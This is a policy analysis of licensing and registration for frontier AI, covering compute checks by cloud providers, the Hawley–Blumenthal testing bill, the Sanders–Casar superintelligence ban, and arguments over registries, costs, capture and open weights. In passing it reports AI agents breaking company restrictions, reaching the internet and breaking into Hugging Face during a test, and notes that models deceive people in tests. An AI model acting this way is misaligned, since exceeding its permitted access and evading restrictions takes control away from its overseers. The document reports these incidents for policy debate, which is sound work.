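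The check would start when the developer asks to rent 16,000 chips for 217 days. The cloud provider would verify the company's identity and find out who owns it, so that a banned company could not rent chips through a shell company. It would then ask for the Training Authorization number and confirm it with the regulator. During the run, it would measure how much computing power the developer used and report any large excess over the authorised amount.

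Each of the developer's chips performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run at the threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could try to hide the run by renting 4,000 chips from each of four providers. Each provider would see only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. Providers would therefore have to report customers at a much lower level, perhaps 300,000 chip-days (about 10²⁵ FLOP), and the regulator would add up the reports for each owner.

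Answering millions of users' questions can take as many chips as training, so chip-days do not show what a customer is using the chips for. The customer could declare its purpose, and the provider could look for signs that contradict it. For example, chips constantly exchange updates during training, although some large models also need heavy traffic between chips to answer questions.

Cloud checks don't cover companies that use their own data centres, such as Google, which also designs its own chips. For these companies, the regulator would need records of chip production and sales, and the right to inspect large data centres. Foreign data centres would be even harder to inspect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some who train large models. Its November 2026 rule on remote access already requires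 licences for some foreign customers. A licence to train would extend such checks to American developers.

*Certified Safe* says research into better ways of tracking and detecting compute is urgently needed, so a law could not assume that this system is ready. Even a perfect version would enforce only the licence to train. It could not stop staff from using a finished model without permission, or catch a developer who reached the same capability with compute below the threshold.

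### The bill that compels testing

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would create a mandatory testing programme but not require a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up the programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Developers would have to take part once they take steps to start a training run for such a system.

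On request, the developer would hand over the model's code, training data and parameters, and details of its design and training. Officials would run classified tests, including attempts to bypass the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers. They would then send the developer a formal report on the risks they found.

No one could deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. Anyone who did so anyway, or refused to take part, would be fined at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The daily minimum is 100 times the daily penalty for failing to register under the FRONTIER Act. A year of minimum fines would be less than 2% of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year in revenue, but the bill sets no maximum.

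The bill requires developers to submit their models for testing and bans deployment if they don't, but it gives officials no power to reject a model because of its test results. If the Department of Energy found that the larger worked model could guide a novice through making a virus, a developer that had cooperated with the testing could still release the model the day after receiving the report.

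It could still delay a release in practice, because the text does not specify when a developer has finished taking part. The department might argue that a company deploying halfway through the tests was not complying, and the company would risk $1 million a day if a court agreed.

Deployment means making the system accessible outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its parameters. Purely internal use is not deployment, but the developer would still have to submit the system for testing. This testing requirement goes further than the EU's rules, which may not apply to an unreleased model.

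The sponsors argue that Congress should collect evidence before deciding how to regulate. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements and on monitoring AI hardware. The Secretary would then update the plan every year. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

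This order of events would let officials learn which tests work before anyone's right to sell a product depended on passing them. That partly answers the objection that nobody yet knows what a licensing standard should require. In the meantime, however, officials could find a severe danger and have no power under the bill to stop it.

The tests would also have to cover a wide range of harms. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists loss of control, terrorist use, and major harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps with a weapon, but not much about its effect on jobs, which depends on how thousands of employers use it.

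A department holding the parameters of all the leading American models would also be a very attractive target for foreign spies, and the bill's operative sections set no specific security standard for protecting the parameters. Officials could reduce this risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, since the bill allows but does not require them to request the parameters.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. As of March 2026, BillTrack50 showed no further action.

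### The bill that requires permission

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would first pause all advanced development. It would permanently prohibit systems above a certain level of ability and require a licence for advanced systems below it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

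Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the threshold for an advanced system is 10²⁵ operations. This matches the EU's threshold and is a tenth of the one in Hawley's bill, so it would cover even the smaller worked model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust the threshold as technology advances.

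After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a true licensing bill because officials could refuse either the charter, which would license the company, or the final approval, which would license a particular product.

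The department would have access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Unlike the European Commission, the department could keep a model off the market without finding an infringement, because the developer would need approval to release it.

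People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Wilkins adds that employees could face ten-year bans from the industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Because the penalties are so severe, the definition of superintelligence matters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined it to include any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor might have argued that such a model was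 already illegal. The bill introduced three weeks later covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The new wording is narrower but still leaves officials to decide which domains count and how to compare a model with a person. The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because today's models can already deceive people in tests, so a strict ban on any capacity for deception could cover most leading models.

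### How long the pause would last

The pause would begin at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The published accounts of the bill give no deadline for either step. The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and in July 2026 the office still had fewer staff than outside experts recommended. The American department could take years to be fully staffed if that means having every specialist it wants.

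The condition also depends on a president who opposes the bill. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress overrode his veto and he then declined to staff the department, he would prolong the pause. He could instead fill the posts quickly and have the department write very weak rules. A fixed date for the first rules, enforceable in court, would reduce both risks.

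### The argument over the ban

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies have already shown they cannot control their models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. Casar told reporters that relying on each company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

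The incidents support outside supervision of testing and internal use, because they began inside the laboratories before any release. They are weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because they involved poorly isolated test environments and inadequately monitored agents, and a licence could require companies to fix both. To justify a ban, the sponsors must also argue that no safeguard would be adequate for a system more capable than people. Some employees of the leading laboratories support the sponsors. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

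Critics on the right object to the concentration of power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve attention but doubts that Washington can manage them, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in a single year. It concedes that running a postal network is a different task, and the comparison shows little because the same federal government also runs the FAA. Its more serious warning is that licensing could be politicised, since one department, whose head the president would choose, would decide which companies can exist and which products they can sell. The unexplained order against Anthropic in June gives the bill's supporters as much reason as its opponents to want published standards and an appeal to a court.

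Even some AI safety campaigners have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others object that an American pause without an agreement with China would let Chinese developers catch up. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one was agreed. The ground American companies lost would depend on the length of the pause, which the bill does not specify.

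In November 2026 the bill, numbered H.R. 10538 in the House, was still in committee. Like Hawley's bill, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is promoting it alongside the sponsors, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to top the Democrats' agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Wilkins reports that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. Even if they all did, the party would have too few seats to override a veto, so the licensing parts are more likely to advance without the ban.

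## The general arguments for and against licensing and registration

Many of the arguments about the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders bill would apply to similar laws in any country. Some apply only to licensing, because they depend on officials being able to refuse a licence. Others also apply to a register that accepts every complete form.

### Governments cannot respond to models they do not know about

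Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, note that officials knew only what developers chose to tell them. The public could not find out who was training the next large model or who would get to use it. With a register, officials would know whom to call after an accident and could more easily enforce existing laws, such as export controls. Staff who read the filings would also learn about the technology before anyone needed their advice on it.

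Hadfield and her co-authors add a democratic argument. Company executives owe their legal duties to shareholders, so they should not be the only people who know enough to decide how fast a powerful technology spreads or what tests it needs. A register leaves those decisions with the companies for now but gives elected officials the information to judge whether that is acceptable.

Registration also makes incident reports more useful. Suppose a hospital and a bank each report strange behaviour in software from different suppliers, and both products run on the same model. Officials can connect the reports only if the model has a common name. Guha and colleagues point out that without one, a regulator may not know which developer to contact or whether a report concerns a version still in use.

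One objection is that dangerous developers will not register. Hadfield and colleagues accept that most developers who comply will mean no harm, but think their compliance helps to distinguish them from the rest. If using an unregistered model is unlawful, a company selling one stands out and deserves a closer look. This works for models with paying customers, but much less well for a group that trains a model for its own use.

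A register also needs enforcement. American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules. Late reports can bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. In the EU, most big developers published their training summaries only as enforcement approached. However, there is evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

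Visibility into AI models is most useful when officials know what they would do with the information. Guha and colleagues doubt that a register of language models is the best defence against biological weapons. They found that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those chatbots gave in a well-known test, and they suggest controlling laboratories and materials instead. Their comparison used early chatbots and is a poor guide to current models, but governments can screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences whether or not they also register models.

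### What compliance costs

*AI Model Registries* proposes a registry designed to keep the burden on developers small. Developers would report information they already have and confirm or update it twice a year. They could register related models as a family and keep full details only for the most capable ones.

Suppose this takes two employees a month each year, and each costs the company $400,000 annually. The total is about $67,000. Meeting duties like those in the EU's safety chapter might take 15 such employees all year, or $6 million. These staffing figures are only illustrative, but they show how differently a fixed cost affects large and small developers:

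| Company's yearly spending on AI | Cost of registering | Cost of the full safety procedure |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 0.3% | 24% |
| $1 billion | 0.007% | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.0007% | 0.06% |

The first row is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the 400-billion-parameter model at the price Heim and Koessler assume. Its developer would hardly notice the cost of registering, but might give up the model if it had to pay for the full procedure.

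Official estimates of compliance costs are a poor guide for frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical €170,000 high-risk system, such as hiring software, into line with the proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

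Licensing and registration have drawbacks beyond the expense of compliance. Developers often update models to fix faults, and Guha and colleagues warn that rules requiring a lot of manual work for each release would delay those fixes. A register would also hold commercial secrets. If a hacker stole its descriptions of training methods, a competitor or a less careful developer could use them. Hadfield and her co-authors would limit the damage by leaving the parameters and training files with the company.

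### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of licensing argue that fines and lawsuits come too late for some mistakes. If a developer publishes the parameters of a model that helps people make a dangerous virus, it cannot recall the copies as a carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes, and a fine would not stop an outbreak.

Theft can have the same effect before release. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the parameters of its LLaMA model. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues recount this leak as part of their case for a development licence.

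Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a model helps find a treatment. Whether a review is worth the wait depends on the size of the danger and on how well the reviewers detect it. Suppose a two-month review costs the public $200 million in delayed benefits, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than:

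$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.2%

If one model in a hundred would cause the disaster once released, reviewers must catch more than a fifth of those models for licensing to be worthwhile. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about whether to require a licence. But better tests strengthen the case for licensing, because a review that misses nearly every dangerous model is as burdensome as a good one.

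Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, rejects any regulation of AI development. He argues that a model is a mathematical function and can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so the law should regulate uses. A company that wanted to connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would need safety checks first. Officials would judge particular uses, which is easier than judging everything a general-purpose model might do.

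But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI itself was running. Rules written for hospitals and power stations would not have covered that test, even if running a test counts as a use, as Howard could argue. Regulating uses also does little about criminals, who will not disclose their plans.

Registration alone cannot prevent irreversible harm, because the developer can release the model as soon as it has filed the form. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore an argument for licensing, or at least for a power to stop a release in an emergency.

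### Companies that cannot afford to be careful alone

A developer that spends three months on extra tests may lose its customers to one that does not. This can push both companies into rushing even if both would prefer to wait. Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and the numbers below are their profits after subtracting each one's share of the expected damage from accidents:

| | B tests for three months | B releases at once |
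|---|---|---|
| **A tests for three months** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 12 |
| **A releases at once** | A gets 12, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

A earns more by releasing at once whether B tests (12 instead of 10) or not (6 instead of 3). The same is true for B, so both release at once and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that makes both companies test removes the temptation to release early.

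The "marginal risk" clauses in some companies' safety frameworks are evidence that developers feel competitive pressure. But companies sometimes hold back even when no law requires it, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. A company may also gain from caution if its customers are banks or hospitals that would leave after a serious accident.

The argument supports a common rule more clearly than it supports a licence. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would also make every large American developer submit to tests, but it would not let officials refuse a release. A licence is necessary only if some companies would release a model that had failed the tests.

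One country's licence also cannot bind competitors elsewhere. If A is American and B is Chinese, an American rule makes A test but leaves B free to rush, so A gets 3. Altman made this argument to senators in 2025. The argument is weaker if the foreign competitor is far behind or needs access to the regulated market. An agreement between governments would address the problem better, but each government would have to verify that the others were complying.

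### Protection for the companies already at the top

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that licensing would leave state-of-the-art AI to a handful of companies, and that this would create new dangers. If thousands of apps run on the same model, a security flaw in it affects them all. If many employers use the model to screen applicants, the same error may get a person rejected by all of them.

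Howard worries more about power. The public would get a restricted service, while employees of the licensed companies could use the complete models, including to build better ones. A board that decided which other companies got licenses might become the most powerful group in the world, and companies would try very hard to control it, a problem economists call regulatory capture.

Evidence from other industries supports part of this. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.141 billion for the median cost of bringing a new drug to the American market. In another study, makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. Research on American health care links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations.

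The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows that regulation can shrink and concentrate markets even without licences. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that in the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics for EU visitors. Concentration among these suppliers rose by 17% over the same period, because websites were more likely to drop the smaller ones.

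These comparisons probably overstate how much a law would affect frontier models. The GDPR applied to a student with a simple app as well as to Google, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require registration only from developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI. Much of the cost of a new drug is for research that a company would need to do even without a licensing requirement. Frontier AI is already concentrated because chips and skilled staff are expensive. Subsidies could help smaller developers comply, but they would not stop a licensing board from favouring its friends.

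The suspicion of capture is reasonable because developers helped make the case for licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for it, and several of Anderljung's co-authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. But Altman later turned against government approval, which suggests he wasn't sure it would protect his company. Groups representing industry, civil society and workers all opposed the much lighter Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies may simply want as little regulation as possible.

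How much a licensing law protects incumbents depends on its details, whoever sponsors it. A public standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a court all make it harder to keep a qualified newcomer out. Companies have much less to gain from capturing a registration system, because no official chooses between applicants. Registration can still favour large companies if the form is long, and an expensive filing would burden the university and open-source researchers who produce much of what outsiders know about AI models.

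### Whether officials can judge a model

Crash tests are useful to buyers because they imitate common accidents. Guha and colleagues argue that nobody can write an equivalent test for a general-purpose model, since people keep finding new uses for it. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-author Carson Ezell raise related problems in *An FDA for AI*. They argue that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly if regulators apply it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because the possible harms are so uncertain.

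The licensed product could be the model's parameters, a chatbot with filters, or an agent that uses the same model to operate a computer. Approving the chatbot would prove little about the agent.

Regulators do have some experience with AI. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use it, including 221 in 2023. But most medical AI does one job, such as looking for signs of a stroke on a scan, and doctors can check its answers against what happened to the patients. Speed is another difficulty. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 2.8 years in 1986–1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, and researchers suspect the agency saved some of that time by accepting less evidence. A ten-month review of an AI model could end after its developer had trained a better one.

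One reply is that the government does not have to do all the work. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reports and audits by outside experts under government supervision, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators follow this approach. Evaluators can supply evidence, but in a licensing system an official must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

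Another reply is that officials learn by doing the job. They could begin with a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme in which companies test products under supervision, before the law requires a licence. Guha and colleagues report that sandboxes helped both regulators and companies in financial technology. Starting this way would delay protection while officials learned, so it suits people who expect the worst dangers to be several years away.

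Officials who run a register also need expertise, because a false statement about training compute looks much like a true one. Their mistakes have smaller consequences, however, because they can correct a wrong entry later, whereas an official who wrongly grants a licence has approved a dangerous model.

### Models that anyone can download, from anywhere

A licence can stop a company from releasing a model, but others may soon match it. Anderljung and colleagues give several early examples:

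- DeepMind had a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it.
- Academic researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and publish their version.
- Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, using LLaMA and answers from an OpenAI model, though later work found that such imitations fell short of the original.

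The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that still holds, a government that refuses a licence to a closed model may delay public access to its abilities by only a few months. The delay could be longer if open-weight developers depend on the leading closed models, for example by training on their outputs.

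Kapoor and Narayanan think licensing would gain a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. Their example is image recognition, where the cost of training a model to a fixed level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in eight to nine years. At the faster rate that Ho and colleagues estimate for language models, better algorithms alone would lower the cost to $1 million in about four and a half years.

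A delay of a few years could still be very useful. Software companies could use the models to find and fix security flaws before attackers have the same models, and DNA suppliers could improve their screening. But the delay would achieve little if nobody used it to prepare, so a licensing law needs a parallel programme to strengthen defences.

Howard thinks wide access is the better defence, since most people will use powerful models to create and protect. Experience with open-source software partly supports this view, because volunteers have found and fixed many flaws that the original programmers missed. This approach works when defenders can distribute a fix quickly. They can patch a web browser in days, but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

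Foreign models are harder to control. An American licensing law would not stop a Chinese developer from posting a model's parameters online, or an American from downloading them. It could bar American cloud companies from hosting the model and businesses from building products on it, which would affect most commercial use but few determined criminals. Companies also redesign products to avoid regulation. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell below the limit.

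The objection that developers can evade licensing partly conflicts with the fear that licensing would protect the leading companies. If anyone can ignore the law and build an equally good model, the law cannot protect those companies very well. Both objections can still be partly right, because a start-up that wants investors and customers has to obey the law, while a criminal group can ignore it. Licensing would then reduce competition without making the public safer from such groups.

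Registers have the same gap, because a foreign developer that posts a model for free may never file, and officials cannot easily force it to. But the developer has less reason to avoid filing a short form than to avoid applying for a license that could be refused, and officials can add a widely used model to the register themselves.

### Products withheld and companies that move

Companies can also respond to a demanding law by delaying their products in that country or withholding them. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only that July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring, and blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its Llama models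 that handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. It later released such models under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU.

Companies made all these decisions before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the disputes behind them were mostly about personal data and competition. The decisions show that companies will delay products over regulation, but not how many models the AI Act has kept out of the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as elsewhere, five days after the new duties began. A company can also blame a law for a delay it needed anyway, for instance to translate and test the product.

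Whether companies move to avoid a rule depends on what triggers it. The EU's duties apply to any model on the EU market, so a developer can't escape them by moving to California, only by giving up its European customers. A licence to train, by contrast, applies where the chips are, so a developer could avoid it by renting a data centre abroad. That is easier for a small company than for one that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips, and governments can make it harder with export controls or by applying the rule to the company wherever it trains.

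Registration is unlikely to drive many companies away from the EU. Few would give up a market of 450 million people to avoid filing a form, unless registering exposed their trade secrets or automatically led to much heavier obligations.

### A register that grows into a licence

Opponents of licensing may resist even a short registration form because it could lead to stricter regulation. The report *AI Model Registries* denies that its proposal is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and recommends keeping licences and compulsory standards out of the register. But it also says a register could make licensing possible, along with audits, limits on who can use a model and compulsory off-switches. Hadfield, who helped write it, had already called registration a foundational step towards licences where the public sees a need for them.

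The worry that registration will turn into licensing is realistic, because setting up a registry is most of the work. Once an agency has a list of models, staff who understand them, and a rule that customers must check that a model is registered, it needs only the power to refuse registration. China's filing system grew this way when officials, who had previously required a filing after launch, added a review before launch.

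A register does not have to grow into a licensing system. Company registers have existed for well over a century without becoming licences, and Biden's notification duty ended before it became anything stricter. Legislators can also make such growth harder by requiring officials to accept every complete form, requiring a court's approval for suspensions, and setting a date on which the register expires unless the legislature renews it.

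Expanding the register may be right if it later provides evidence of severe danger. The problem would be an agency expanding it gradually, through guidance and informal pressure, without a vote. This is the only major objection that applies to registers but not to licences.

### Free speech and prior approval

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak, known as prior restraints. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

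A developer could argue that publishing a model is a form of speech. The argument is weaker for parameters than for source code, because programmers read code to learn from one another, while hardly anyone can read billions of numbers. Courts have also allowed laws aimed at what software does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it. A chatbot's answers raise a separate issue, since users may have a right to receive information even if the chatbot has no right to speak.

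*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection, but that this doesn't rule out licensing. Refusing a license because a model helps novices make a virus would be far easier to defend than refusing one because of the model's political answers, which is the kind of test China requires.

Procedure could be a bigger obstacle. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film licensing systems to decide quickly, provide prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. If courts gave AI models the same protection, an American licensing law would lose its main feature, because officials would have to show that a model was dangerous. An emergency power that makes the government go to a judge, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, would fit those requirements much better.

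Other constitutional limits apply even if a model is not speech. An agency can require licences only if Congress has given it the power. Due process requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If a company spends $100 million on a training run that officials authorised, the law should specify what hearing the company gets before they forbid the model's release.

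Registers raise a smaller free-speech problem, which is that the US Constitution also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 an appeals court found that California had probably exceeded that limit when it required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring a company to report a model's size and training compute confidentially should be fairly safe, because these are plain facts. A law that makes a company publish its opinions on catastrophic risk is more open to challenge.
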